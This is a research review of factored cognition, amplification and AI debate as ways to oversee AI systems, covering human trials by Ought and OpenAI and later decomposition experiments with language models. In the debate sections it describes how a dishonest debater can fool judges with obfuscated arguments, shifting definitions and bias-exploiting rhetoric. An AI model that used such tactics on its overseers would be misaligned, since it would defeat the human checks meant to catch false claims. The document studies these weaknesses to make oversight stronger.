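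Meta-execution is more flexible than these workflows, since each agent chooses its next operation after seeing the result of the last. But an agent deep in the tree may be the first to discover that the whole plan is mistaken. It can only mention this in its reply, and the agents above it have to recognise that the remark matters and pass it on. Software designers have since borrowed many of the same workflows for chains of language-model calls. *Designing LLM Chains by Adapting Techniques from Crowdsourcing Workflows* (2023) analyses 107 papers from the literature they draw on.

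### How much each participant could see

All these people saw far more than a low-bandwidth overseer is allowed to see. The estimates below assume a reading speed of 240 words a minute, six characters per word including the space, and about one bit of information per character of English.

| Setting | What one person may read in a turn | Limit | Most they could take in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relay | The problem, all earlier notes and all the code | 10 minutes | 2,400 words, or about 14,000 bits |
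| Mosaic with a time limit | One workspace | 90 seconds | 360 words, or about 2,200 bits |
| Mosaic with a text limit | One workspace | 400 characters coming in | About 67 words, or 400 bits |
| Low-bandwidth overseer | One of 10⁸ permitted inputs | A fixed set, however long the overseer has | About 27 bits |

Even the 400-character limit allows roughly 10¹²⁰ different inputs, far more than the 10³⁰ that Christiano considered unsafe. People in Mosaic could also remember earlier workspaces and had discussed strategy with one another, whereas the low-bandwidth limit covers everything an agent has seen since its creation.

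The arithmetic task comes closest to the stricter condition. If each price is under ten dollars and the running total stays under a hundred, there are 1,000 × 10,000 = 10⁷ possible pairs of price and total, which fits within the allowance. Ten strangers who each added one price and saw only the numbers would satisfy the condition, but Cheng and colleagues had one person add all ten prices.

The trials limited people's time or context, but none tested a low-bandwidth overseer. Because the people in them were less restricted than that, a convincing failure would still count against a low-bandwidth overseer, but a success would not count in its favour.

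### Companies, crowds and copies

In 2022, the alignment researcher John Wentworth used the relay to argue against solving problems by dividing them up. He called his argument a deliberately one-sided rant that conveyed his intuitions, not his considered view. Drawing mainly on ordinary working life, he argued that bureaucracies work badly, even though most people in them are decent and trying to help, because good coordination is scarce and so are people who can connect one specialist's knowledge with another's.

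Wentworth's example is a business owner who needs a contract. The owner knows what the business needs and a lawyer knows the law, but he expects that an owner who also knew the law would usually write a much better contract than the two of them together. People have had this problem for centuries, and anyone who solved it could make a lot of money, yet he sees no good general solution.

He thought the relay had gone exactly as one would expect from experience. A participant had told him that the shared documents were mostly useless and that people kept repeating one another's work. Eventually one person, usually the same one, would ignore the notes and solve the whole problem in a single turn. This doesn't match Prize Strings, where players built on earlier players' work, but it may well describe other chains.

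Rohin Shah had expected something similar before anyone played. For one hard problem, he predicted a relay would be more than 50 times slower than a person working alone, which meant over 250 hours and 1,500 players. For a problem that takes 45 minutes, he thought the fifth player might ignore the first four, work out the answer, and leave instructions for the others to program it. But he was more hopeful than Wentworth about HCH, for reasons the relay did not test.

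One reason is that a company has to teach its methods to every employee, so an elaborate procedure takes more training as the staff grows. Developers who use copies of a single model can work out the procedure once. Shah's impression was that relay players could have done significantly better if they had agreed on a good procedure in advance. He also argued that if each agent can ask two subquestions, 100 rounds of amplification approximate a group of 2¹⁰⁰ agents, which could use strategies that no human organisation can. Wentworth accepted the first point but not the second. He replied that bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow, and that there would have to be a positive reason to expect the trend to reverse at enormous sizes.

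Shah and Wentworth also disagreed about whether it helps that copies want the same thing. Dai sided with Shah, though he was sceptical of HCH himself. He argued that economists who explain why organisations are inefficient nearly always assume that their members have different interests, and that without this assumption most of the inefficiency disappears from their models. Wentworth answered that people who share a goal still need to find out what each of them knows. He had worked at startups of about 20 people where hardly anyone was pursuing personal advantage, and they still had plenty of coordination problems.

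Another participant supported him with a story from a shared house during the pandemic. The housemates trusted one another but spent hours each week negotiating rules about take-away food and walks with friends. They then agreed that each person could do as they liked if they estimated the risk and paid the house a dollar for every one-in-a-million chance of catching Covid. The arguments mostly stopped, because everyone could tell from the price how bad a risk was for the others.

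Dai was not persuaded that this would be a serious problem for HCH, which has unlimited labour. If finding out what others know only takes a lot of work, the tree can do that work. He asked why shared aims and unlimited labour would still not be enough.

An engineer gave the best answer in the discussion. He described teams of ten people designing complicated devices, who had to keep explaining things to one another until each understood much of what the others were doing. Sometimes the best solution to a problem with a laser was to change an algorithm, and sometimes the customer's real requirement was not quite what the team had thought. He did not believe that a hundred people, each with a tenth of the time, could replace the ten. In another discussion, a critic of factored cognition compared ordinary thinking to a meeting where someone sits quietly and speaks up only when a colleague suggests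 an idea they tried last week. Under factored cognition, that person would already have presented a report and left.

An unlimited tree could partly make up for this. For each past failure, it could ask a separate agent whether that failure is a reason to reject the new proposal. This replaces the colleague's memory with an exhaustive search. Dai is right that the extra labour doesn't matter in HCH, but it would matter in a real system, where a distilled model has to learn to answer these questions well. The search also doesn't help with the laser until some agent thinks of asking about algorithms.

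Saunders had earlier objected to picturing HCH as a crowd of hired workers. In that picture, someone like Bob, a well-meaning Mechanical Turk worker, receives a question and divides it up as best he can. Saunders thought Bob's good intentions were not enough reason to trust the result. He considered HCH stronger when safety researchers prepare the responses beforehand, either in a lookup table or through a manual they have tested on people like Bob. He pointed out that a person with a manual can still do a few things a table can't, such as answer correctly when the question contains a typo.

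Saunders was writing about safety, but this kind of preparation should also affect competence, and the volunteers in Ought's trials had very little of it. Another forum commenter did not expect a small number of people to solve hard textbook exercises in pieces without aids such as software that reuses earlier answers, and doubted that Ought had expected it either. According to this commenter, Ought chose tasks on which success would support a case for safety, but failure would not show that factored cognition can't work.

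This makes the relay weak evidence for Wentworth's view. It doesn't help the other side either, because people who predict failure in every practical trial lose their best chance of showing that they are right. Wentworth's argument from companies is less affected by this problem, since he can draw on a vast number of attempts by experienced people. When a commenter replied that larger startups tend to be worth more, Wentworth agreed that a hundred people can do more in a month than one, but questioned whether they can do it when none of them does a large share of the thinking. He accepted that some problems divide well, as assembly lines show, but argued that a plan for aligning AI could fail because of a single important problem that doesn't.

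He did think one of Shah's points was worth testing. If copies can share a procedure too elaborate for any company to teach its staff, testing such procedures on people "should be a high priority". Ought had reached a similar view from its own sessions. It wanted a mostly fixed group of participants who could become expert at dividing questions and improve their strategies together, and it had begun running relays in teams.

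## Experiments in which people judge one step of an argument

The relay players and the people in Mosaic had to work out how to divide a problem as well as do the work. In Ought's next experiment, published in January 2020, an expert wrote out a complete argument, so participants didn't have to plan. Each participant saw one step at a time and only had to judge whether it held. This method, called factored evaluation, may be enough for an overseer if the system being trained can write the arguments and people can tell sound arguments from unsound ones.

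### Claims about film reviews

Each trial started with a random review by the American film critic Roger Ebert. An expert read the whole review and wrote a claim about it, for example that the film takes a progressive view of relations between men and women. The claim was either at least 90 percent likely to be true or at least 90 percent likely to be false. The same expert then built the best case for the claim, whether or not it was true, from a few subclaims, each supported by quotations from the review. Another expert added rebuttals, which also had to be quotations.

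The judges had not read the review. Some saw the main claim with its subclaims and had to say how likely the claim was if all the subclaims were true. Others saw a single subclaim with the quotations for and against it. To test whether the structure helped, Ought prepared three versions of each argument. Judges saw only the main claim at depth 0, the claim with quotations at depth 1, and the version with subclaims at depth 2.

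At least four people estimated how likely each step was to hold, and the step passed if a chosen percentile of their estimates reached a chosen threshold. If four judges thought a step was 10, 20, 30 and 40 percent likely to hold, the 25th percentile would be 17.5 percent, and the step would fail at a threshold of 50 percent. An argument passed only if every step passed.

This rule suited Ought, which was more concerned about accepting false claims than about rejecting true ones. But the rule rejects sound arguments more often as they get longer. If judges passed each sound step 90 percent of the time, independently of the other steps, a sound argument of five steps would pass 59 percent of the time, and one of twenty steps only 12 percent.

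Ought built arguments about 51 reviews and had enough judgements to analyse 49 of them. It collected 2,722 judgements: 826 at depth 0, 344 at depth 1 and 1,552 at depth 2. Arguments at depth 2 had 4.2 steps on average. In the results below, precision is the share of passed claims that were true, and recall is the share of true claims that passed.

| Depth | True claims that passed | False claims that passed | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
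|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 1.0 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

The counts for depths 0 and 1 add up to 51 arguments, but Ought elsewhere reports 24 true and 25 false claims at every depth, which makes 49. The difference is too small to matter.

A much bigger problem is that Ought chose the settings after seeing the data. For each depth separately, it looked for the percentile and threshold that passed the most true claims while keeping precision above 80 percent. This can make judges look better than they are, as it did at depth 0, where they had nothing on which to base a judgment. Their median answer was 50 percent for true and false claims alike, and when they had to choose, they were right about only 20 of the 51 claims. Yet the fitted settings gave them perfect precision, because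 the only two claims that passed happened to be true. Rejecting every claim would have been right 51 percent of the time, which is a fairer baseline for the 69 percent at depth 2.

Other settings did worse. With the median judgement and a threshold of 75 percent, accuracy at depth 2 fell to 0.55, precision to 0.60 and recall to 0.25. The best settings used the 1st percentile, which with seven or eight judges per step is almost the same as the lowest answer. A typical argument received about 32 judgements, and it was usually rejected if one person gave one step much less than 23 percent. Such a strict rule worked best because judges disagreed widely about the same step and tended to believe what they read. For most of the false claims that experts had written, the average answer was above 50 percent.

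The experiment gives some evidence that isolated judges can find bad steps. When each step was scored by the 25th percentile of its judges' answers, nine of the arguments for false claims had a step that scored below 25 percent, compared with one of the arguments for true claims. But the experiment did not show that depth 2 was better than depth 1, even though judges of the main claim could see up to 600 characters at depth 2 and only 400 at depth 1. For a universal overseer, performance should keep improving as the tree grows, and two levels were too few to show whether it would.

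Ought lists other reasons for caution. The experts were its own employees and were told to choose claims that suited an argument of depth 2. Some participants judged several steps of the same argument, though Ought tried to avoid this and excluded the judgements of those who said it had influenced them. The judges also saw far more than a low-bandwidth overseer could.

### Context that does not fit into a quotation

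One expert wrote the false claim that a film features a group of high-school activists. In the supporting quotations, the critic described the activists as rich "kids" who are angry with their parents, and the film as being about "slumming brats". Someone who reads only these lines might well picture teenagers. The critic meant adults who behave childishly, and other remarks make this fairly clear, such as a mention that one of the activists has graduated from college. But these remarks are spread over a review of perhaps 5,000 characters, and a rebuttal could have only 200 characters.

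Ought describes the general pattern in terms of probability. Let S be the false claim, q the supporting quotation and t the full text of the review:

P(S | q) > 0.6, but P(S | q, t) < 0.1

A single rebuttal may not help the judge if the evidence is spread across the review. Suppose the review contains five separate hints, each of which reduces the odds that the activists are in high school by a factor of 1.7 (these figures are invented). A judge who starts at 60 percent and sees one hint goes down to 47 percent, which is still close to an even chance. A judge who sees all five goes down to just under 10 percent. The expert who chose the rebuttal has read the whole review and knows the claim is false, but no short passage would give the judge the same confidence.

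This is a measurable form of Dai's translation problem. Nobody knows how much of a translator's skill depends on reading the whole sentence, but in the film experiment researchers can ask readers of the quotation and readers of the review for a probability and compare their answers. In the pattern above, the answers differ by more than 50 percentage points.

However, the missing knowledge here is all in print. A patient reader could list the hints, so this may be the milder kind of tacit knowledge, which people can state one part at a time but not all at once. A larger tree could then recover it by giving each hint to a different judge and asking another judge what the hints imply together. Ought proposed something similar, in which a rebuttal could be a claim with its own supporting quotations. It would be harder to recover the sense of tone a reader needs to recognize "kids" as an insult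 rather than a description. Judges may lack the necessary context even if they know English perfectly.

Missing evidence causes a different difficulty. According to another false claim, a critic was glad that a film's political statement had reached the whole world despite a ban in China. The subclaims mentioned the film's politics and the critic's excitement that the film was spreading, but the critic was excited about its artistic treatment of history. Judges overlooked the gap, and the expert who wrote the rebuttal could not point it out, because no quotation shows that something is absent. With the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50, Ought counted nine false claims that passed, and in eight of them judges had failed to notice missing evidence.

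Under the same settings, twelve true claims failed. Mistakes by the experts contributed to eight of these, but in six the evidence was ambiguous or indirect. For example, a critic may spend a paragraph describing the small humiliations that a decent woman puts up with until she snaps, without ever saying that the film is good. The paragraph as a whole is warm, but no single sentence gives much evidence of the film's quality. Short quotations therefore make some true claims hard to prove, in addition to making some false ones easy to support.

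### Debates about physics

When an argument comes from an expert in physics, judges lack the concepts as well as the context they lacked with the film review. *Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) describes experiments at OpenAI in the second half of 2019, in which two people who understood a physics problem argued before a judge who didn't. One debater defended the right answer honestly, and the other defended a wrong one by any means available. The team wanted judges to choose correctly more than 90 percent of the time after reading for at most ten minutes.

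They had tried text questions for which the judge saw only limited quotations, but moved to problems from the book *Thinking Physics* because these require unfamiliar ideas. A typical question asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. (It stays the same, because a floating object pushes aside its own weight of water and the air weighs almost nothing.)

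Free-form debates did not work reliably, even with clever judges who spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters ignored awkward questions, pretended not to understand them, or replied with questions of their own. Barnes and colleagues therefore introduced a structure much like a claim tree. Each debater supported a position with two to four claims in no more than 250 characters. The debaters then objected to each other's claims, and the next round dealt with only one disputed objection. The judge decided the whole debate on the narrow claim in the final round, using earlier rounds only for context.

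This made evasion harder, but claims became ambiguous when they lost their context. In a problem about an iceberg with air trapped inside, a dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the surrounding water spills over. The iceberg's "displacement" could mean the space that the ice alone takes up below the waterline, which does increase because ice moves down into space that the air used to occupy. It could also mean all the water that the ice and air push aside together, which stays the same. If the honest debater denied the increase, the opponent could claim to have meant the ice alone. If the honest debater accepted the increase but denied that water would spill, the opponent could switch to the other meaning. Either defence looks reasonable to someone who sees only one step.

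The team's remedy was cross-examination. Whenever a debater makes a statement, the rules save a copy of the debater, and the opponent can later ask the copy what the statement meant. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument is under attack, so it can't choose the convenient meaning. Meta-execution allows the same thing, since its agents never change and others can return to an earlier one. With people, the team had to improvise, so either the debaters went back and replayed the debate when an answer came as a surprise, or a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate answered instead.

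### Errors that nobody can locate

After improving the rules, the researchers found a problem they could not fix, which *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) calls the problem of obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater can often produce a long argument for a false conclusion in which only a few steps are wrong and neither debater knows which. The honest debater knows the conclusion is false but can only say that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

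Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a number with 617 digits. A quick mathematical test shows that it is not prime, but nobody is known to have found its factors. A dishonest debater arguing that it is prime can pick a number X and claim that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above X. At least one of these claims must be false. To say which, the honest debater would have to know where the factors are, and nobody knows an efficient way to find them. If the honest debater challenges one claim, the dishonest debater divides that range in two, and so on.

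Barnes and Christiano doubt that this example would fool a judge in practice, because the honest debater could explain that finding factors is much harder than testing whether a number is prime. They include it because the same trick worked on every physics problem they had been studying. The dishonest debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50 percent likely to be true if the answer is wrong. The debater then argues that the subclaim is true and that the answer follows from it, and supports each of these two claims in the same way.

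A version in formal logic shows why the error becomes so hard to find. Let F be a false claim and A a claim that is equally likely to be true or false. The debater asserts A, and also asserts "if A, then F". Exactly one of these must be wrong. If A is false, the first assertion is wrong and the second counts as true, because logicians treat an if-then statement as true when its first part is false. If A is true, then "if A, then F" is wrong. The debater then supports both assertions with the help of two more claims, B and C, which are also equally likely to be true or false. The argument now has four steps:

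1. If B, then A.
2. If step 1 is true, then A is true.
3. If C, then "if A, then F".
4. If step 3 is true, then "if A, then F" is true.

| Facts that nobody in the debate knows | The only false step |
|---|---|
| A is false and B is true | 1 |
| A is false and B is false | 2 |
| A is true and C is true | 3 |
| A is true and C is false | 4 |

Each step is 75 percent likely to be true, even though the conclusion is certainly false. After ten rounds of splitting there are 1,024 steps, one of which is false. A judge who could recognise a false step and checked 50 at random would find the false one about 5 percent of the time.

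Ought's weakest-step rule would still reject this argument if judges examined every step and made no mistakes. Examining every step is feasible with five steps but not with a billion. The appeal of debate was that a skilled opponent could lead the judge to the flaw. Barnes and Christiano conclude that without such an opponent, people can trust an argument only if it is small enough to search for flaws, or robust enough that it would take many flaws to overturn it. They believe that many important decisions have no argument of either kind.

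Rejecting every long argument would not help, because honest arguments can be long too. One honest argument about the iceberg had about 30 questions in less than half of its tree. The judge often had to be at least 99 percent confident to decide the final questions correctly, which is probably unrealistic. Honest and dishonest cases therefore look much the same to the judge. In both, the argument is complicated and every step that anyone checks seems fine, but one side insists that there is an error somewhere.

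An expert may have a good idea which argument is suspect but no argument that would justify it to a layperson, because the idea comes from experience. For example, someone who has solved many physics problems may feel that one approach to a problem will get messy and another will stay clean. In their replies to readers, the researchers said that debate probably doesn't work very well for knowledge that people gain by finding patterns in data, and they mentioned learning the prior as an attempt to fill this gap. So the translator's difficulty affects the person defending the truth as well as the person judging it.

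The same replies apply the problem to amplification. A tree of agents might split a question into others that the trained model doesn't know how to answer. Sometimes the only way to tell this tree from a good one would be to unpack all of it. Christiano's agents are meant to be cooperative, so they would not do this on purpose, but they could still choose a bad split by mistake. The researchers had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the errors in their physics arguments, so some of the errors may have been hard to find only for these debaters.

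### A debater who gives only probabilities

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes new rules under which the honest side does not have to find the error. Alice, the prover, splits a claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, only says how probable each one is. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the next round is about that subclaim. She earns points when Bob's later answers are inconsistent with his earlier ones in the direction she named. In the last round, human judgement replaces Bob's answer.

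Suppose Alice offers ten subclaims for a false conclusion, and exactly one is false, but neither player knows which. Bob can say that the conclusion is false and that each subclaim is 90 percent likely to be true. Alice will probably pick a true one, so Bob is wrong by only 10 percentage points. If she does the same with that subclaim, he is wrong by about one point in the next round. Alice wins almost nothing, and Bob doesn't have to find the flaw. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can always find probabilities good enough to limit Alice's average winnings in this way, using computation proportional to hers.

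A dishonest Bob could say the same thing about a sound argument with ten true subclaims. To stop him, the honest Alice needs an argument whose conclusion remains likely when each subclaim is slightly uncertain. The paper calls this stability. An argument is stable with parameter ρ if, for any ε, the conclusion has at most a ρ × ε chance of being wrong when each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong.

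If two-thirds of published studies support a certain drug, a critic can overturn the claim that most do only by discrediting a sixth of all the studies, which is a quarter of the favourable ones. The critic therefore has to give each favourable study a one-in-four chance of being wrong, so ρ is 4. An argument of ten steps that all have to hold has a ρ of 10, because a one-in-ten chance of error at each step is enough to make the conclusion certainly false if exactly one step always fails.

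The honest Alice's guaranteed reward is 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of levels in the argument. With three levels, this is 1/256 for the drug and 1/10,000 for the ten-step argument. Bob's work also grows very quickly with the number of subclaims, q. The bound on his work contains the factor q × 2^(3q), which is 128 for two subclaims, about 16,000 for four and over ten billion for ten.

The proof that false arguments lose does not depend on stability. But Alice also loses if she has only an unstable argument for a true claim, because the rules provide no way to distinguish it from an unstable argument for a false one. The method is therefore safer but less useful, since it gives up some true claims, including those that rest on long chains of reasoning. It also assumes that the honest Alice can correctly answer every question in her own argument, so it doesn't help a translator who can't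 break her knowledge down into such questions. Three of the researchers found an error in an earlier version of the main theorem and corrected it by defining stability differently.

### Judges who cannot check the source

These theorems assume that the human judgement at the bottom of the argument is correct. Experiments with human judges show that this is far from true when people have to rely on what others choose to tell them.

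*Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk about earlier work, describes an experiment in which New York University debate team members argued about a story that the judges could not read. Judges did significantly better after a debate than after consultancy with a single adviser, and their confidence matched their accuracy more closely. In two later studies, AI systems argued about matters of fact, and the judges had to decide from the arguments and what they already knew. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited people with mainstream or sceptical views on COVID-19. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested 507 people on little-known developments in science and technology, about half of whom began with a false belief about the topic.

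| Study | What the judges received | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, all judges | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues, mainstream views | Debate | 64.2% | 71.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues, mainstream views | One adviser | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | One adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

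An opponent clearly helps, compared with a single adviser who may be wrong, but the size of the gain in the 2026 study needs careful interpretation. The judges in the debate condition started below the 50 percent they would have scored by guessing between the two possible answers. A procedure that only made them doubt their judgment and guess would have produced about half of the improvement.

The result for voting is more directly relevant to isolated judges. Combining people's separate verdicts gave the highest accuracy of any method for human judges. On these questions, letting judges talk after the debate did not raise their accuracy, which was 63.0 percent before the discussion and 62.2 percent after it. But even the highest accuracy was well short of the 90 percent that the OpenAI team had wanted. The judges were members of the public with no training in judging debates, and each saw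 only one.

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 judges read a debate about who was guilty in a detective story, without seeing the story. In most debates, the researchers had an AI system rewrite one side's speeches to exploit a human weakness, for example by adding jargon, padding or a logical fallacy, while keeping the facts of the story the same. The rewrites moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether or not it was right. The sample was too small to show an effect for any one trick. The researchers kept only rewritten debates that swayed at least one of six language models, so rhetoric in ordinary debates might be less effective.

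Judges were right 63 percent of the time when the side naming the true culprit spoke first and 41 percent when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute this difference to speaking order. But the experiment used only four stories, and the true side always spoke first in two of them and second in the other two. The difference could be partly because some stories were easier than others.

A more skilled judge might recognize misleading rhetoric but would still not have the story. In tests with AI judges, *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) found that greater capability did not make up for a missing source. What a judge focuses on may also matter. Among the people who explained their verdicts to Liu and colleagues, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for the rest. Nobody told them to, so they may simply have been more careful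 readers.

Everyone in this last experiment read a complete debate of six speeches, which leaves room for padding and for a memorable first impression. A judge who sees one claim and 200 characters of evidence is much less exposed to such tricks, and Christiano's original reason for showing an overseer so little was to protect them from persuasive material. But the same restriction left judges in the film review experiment without context. Nobody has yet compared judges who read a whole argument with judges who read a single step of it to find out whether persuasive tricks or missing context does more harm.

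## Decomposition with language models in place of people

A language model, a neural network trained to predict text, can take the place of the volunteers in Ought's trials. A developer can start thousands of copies at once, all with the same abilities. Isolating the copies from one another takes no effort, because each call to the model starts with only the text it receives.

Each copy also brings everything it learned in training to its fragment. A model that receives only the word "glace" can list "ice" and "chills" because it trained on a lot of French. Splitting the sentence leaves this knowledge intact but hides the earlier remark about the coat, which indicates the right meaning. Experiments with language models therefore mainly measure what a task loses when no copy sees the fragments together. They are a weaker test of Christiano's claim about universality, because an impoverished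 overseer would have to build up its competence from small inputs, whereas these models learned theirs from long texts.

### Early results from 2021 to 2023

In one of the early experiments, *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, including Christiano, trained GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, to summarise novels. The researchers decided in advance how to divide the task. The model summarised small sections of a book, then summarised those summaries, until a single summary covered the whole. People could use the model's summaries of the smaller parts to judge the results quickly without having read the book.

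The summaries were sensible but matched the quality of human ones for only about 5 percent of books. Another model that read the summaries instead of the books still achieved competitive results on a standard set of questions about books and film scripts, so the summaries must have kept many of the facts. A whole novel was much too long for GPT-3 to read at once, so there is no score for summarizing a book without splitting it. We therefore can't tell how much of the shortfall came from splitting and how much from the model.

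Ought also moved from volunteers to language models. In *Iterated Decomposition* (2023), a human developer designs how a program splits the task of answering scientific questions, so the developer does most of the planning rather than the model. The developer starts with a trivial split, compares the program's answers with correct ones, traces each failure to a particular step, and then divides or rewrites that step. Ought found that the splits improved performance mostly by helping the model use long texts better.

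*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) tested how answering subquestions in isolation affects the faithfulness of a model's written reasoning, meaning whether the answer depends on that reasoning. In ordinary chain-of-thought reasoning, the model writes its steps and answer in one continuous text, while in factored decomposition a separate call answers each subquestion without access to the rest. Factored decomposition gave the most faithful reasoning and the least accurate answers. A version that kept the subquestions together in one text fell in between on both measures. The experiment covered only four sets of questions and one model, but it showed the trade-off Christiano had worried about, in which making the reasoning easier to oversee makes the system less capable.

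### A long text as a stored object

More recent systems leave the splitting to the model. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) describes a system that uses stored text much as meta-execution uses pointers. A program stores the user's text as a variable and gives the main model only the text's length and its beginning. The model then writes code to look at parts of the text, cut it up, and call other models on the pieces. It receives only the start of any long output, so it has to keep its results in other variables, and it can return one of these as the answer without having read it in full.

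The researchers used GPT-5 as the main model and the smaller GPT-5-mini for the sub-calls. GPT-5 can read at most 272,000 tokens at once. A token is a word or part of a word, on average about four characters of English. The costs below are averages per question.

| Task | Length of text in tokens | Unsplit GPT-5 | Stored text, no sub-calls | Stored text, one layer of sub-calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
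| Questions about a code repository | 23,000 to 4.2 million | 24.0 ($0.13) | 58.0 ($0.18) | 62.0 ($0.11) |
| Questions about 1,000 documents | 6 to 11 million | 0.0 | 88.0 ($0.44) | 91.3 ($0.99) |
| Classifying and counting entries in a list | 131,000 | 44.0 ($0.14) | 36.0 ($0.37) | 56.0 ($0.43) |
| Finding pairs of entries in a list | 32,000 | 0.1 ($0.16) | 43.9 ($0.69) | 58.0 ($0.33) |

The 1,000 documents did not fit into GPT-5's context window, so its score of zero shows only that it could not read them. Letting the model search a stored text, without any sub-calls, produced most of the improvement on the documents and the code. OpenCode, an ordinary coding agent that received the documents as a file, scored 94.0, slightly better than the recursive system.

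The lists are a better test of splitting because they fit into the window. To count how many entries are of a certain kind, the model has to decide what each entry means. In the individual runs that Zhang and colleagues examined, a model without sub-calls fell back on keyword searches, while a model with sub-calls classified the list line by line. An entry's kind doesn't depend on the other entries, so each call can classify one entry without seeing the rest, and a program can do the counting. This cost three times as much as asking GPT-5 directly. Across all the tasks, the typical recursive run was cheaper than the typical unsplit one, but a few runs in which the model struggled to find an answer raised the average.

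On the pairs task, GPT-5 kept improving when sub-calls could make their own sub-calls, as a universal group should. Its score rose from 58.0 with one layer to 65.5 with two and 76.0 with three, at little extra cost. But Qwen3-Coder, an open model, got worse with a second layer. On the counting task it scored 36.0 unsplit, 48.0 with one layer and 26.0 with two. It often made mistakes in its code, and extra layers gave it more chances to make them. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), which repeated part of the work with two other open models, also reports redundant sub-calls, broken output formats and a steep rise in the number of tokens.

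### Who finds the split

Zhang and colleagues also tested GPT-5.2 on hard reasoning problems made up of subproblems that depend on one another. They compared the model working on each problem whole with a recursive version that had to work out how to divide the problems itself, and with a version that received hints on how to divide them. They scored each version by the percentage of problems it solved.

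| Subject | Unsplit | Model finds the split | Model receives hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 26.0 | 5.6 | 32.0 |
| Computer science | 40.4 | 11.0 | 46.0 |
| Chemistry | 37.0 | 50.0 | 52.0 |
| Logic | 53.6 | 86.7 | 99.0 |
| Chess | 36.6 | 93.0 | 99.0 |

In mathematics, the same model with the same tools solved nearly six times as many problems once someone told it how to divide them. So the model could already solve the pieces but had difficulty finding them, much as Ought had expected. The tools probably also contributed to the large gains in logic and chess, since the recursive version could run code and the version that didn't divide problems only wrote text.

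A model can learn from examples to divide work better. Zhang and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on 1,000 examples of how a much larger one had run the top level of the tree. They didn't train it separately for the sub-calls, because language models already answer short questions. Its median improvement on the four long-text tasks was 28 percent, although the examples came from unrelated tasks. Including examples of a good split in the prompt also improved GPT-5's results on the counting task, even when the examples were unrelated to it.

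In these systems, the main model can still read anything it prints. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) studies a stricter arrangement, in which a call opens a separate working text for a subproblem and returns only the answer to the parent. This is close to plain HCH. The parent can't detect a bad step in the child's reasoning unless it makes another call to check for one.

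### A million moves without a mistake

The most extreme split so far gives each call to a language model a single move in a puzzle. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used the Towers of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another using a third. The player moves one disk at a time and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. Moving 20 disks takes at least 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, language models working alone usually succeeded with up to five or six disks, which take 31 or 63 moves, and failed almost every time with more.

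The researchers supplied the method, which was to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move had not involved it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that left it in place. Each call to the model included the rules, this method, the previous move and the current position of the disks. The model replied with one move and the new position, which the program passed to the next call.

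A small model, GPT-4.1-mini, made all the moves, with several copies voting on each one. The program kept asking until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. Suppose that a copy is right with probability p, and that all the wrong answers agree, which is the worst case. The vote then chooses the right move with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

The copies made about one error in a thousand replies of normal length, which without voting would mean roughly a thousand mistakes over the whole puzzle. With k = 3, the vote fails about once in a billion moves, and the chance of finishing without a mistake is about 99.9 percent. Voting depends on small pieces, because copies that each write out a long series of moves will rarely agree exactly. By the researchers' formula, reaching the same reliability with 10,000 moves per call instead of one would cost more than ten thousand times as much.

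The system solved the puzzle without an error. It needed at least three model calls for every move, so over three million calls. Meyerson and colleagues chose the model by estimating the cost of the full run from a sample of moves, and report that this choice saved thousands of dollars compared with the other commercial models they considered. More advanced reasoning models were not much more accurate on a single move.

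Voting is less reliable when copies make the same mistake, and identical copies sometimes do. Discarding replies that were very long or wrongly formatted made such shared errors less frequent. On move 10,241, the program needed 18 votes because several copies read the list of disks on one peg in the wrong order and proposed the same illegal move. The right answer was still the most common one, but if an input made the wrong answer more common, as an attack would, more votes would make the program more likely to choose it.

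The experiment comes close to what Dai meant by human transistors. The researchers acknowledge that a short program could solve the puzzle. They chose it to test whether models can reliably carry out a known method, and deliberately did not test whether models can devise one. The result is strong evidence for universality in the computer scientist's sense, where someone else supplies the program, but has almost no bearing on universality in Christiano's sense.

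In *Decompose, Don't Expand* (2026), ordinary code handled everything that follows fixed rules, and a language model handled only the remainder. Nine models, from a very small one with 494 million parameters to one of the most capable available, then scored identically on the subtasks, and the work cost about a tenth as much. The strength of the model still mattered only for the one task that could not be divided. Most of the competence on the subtasks therefore probably came from whoever designed the split.

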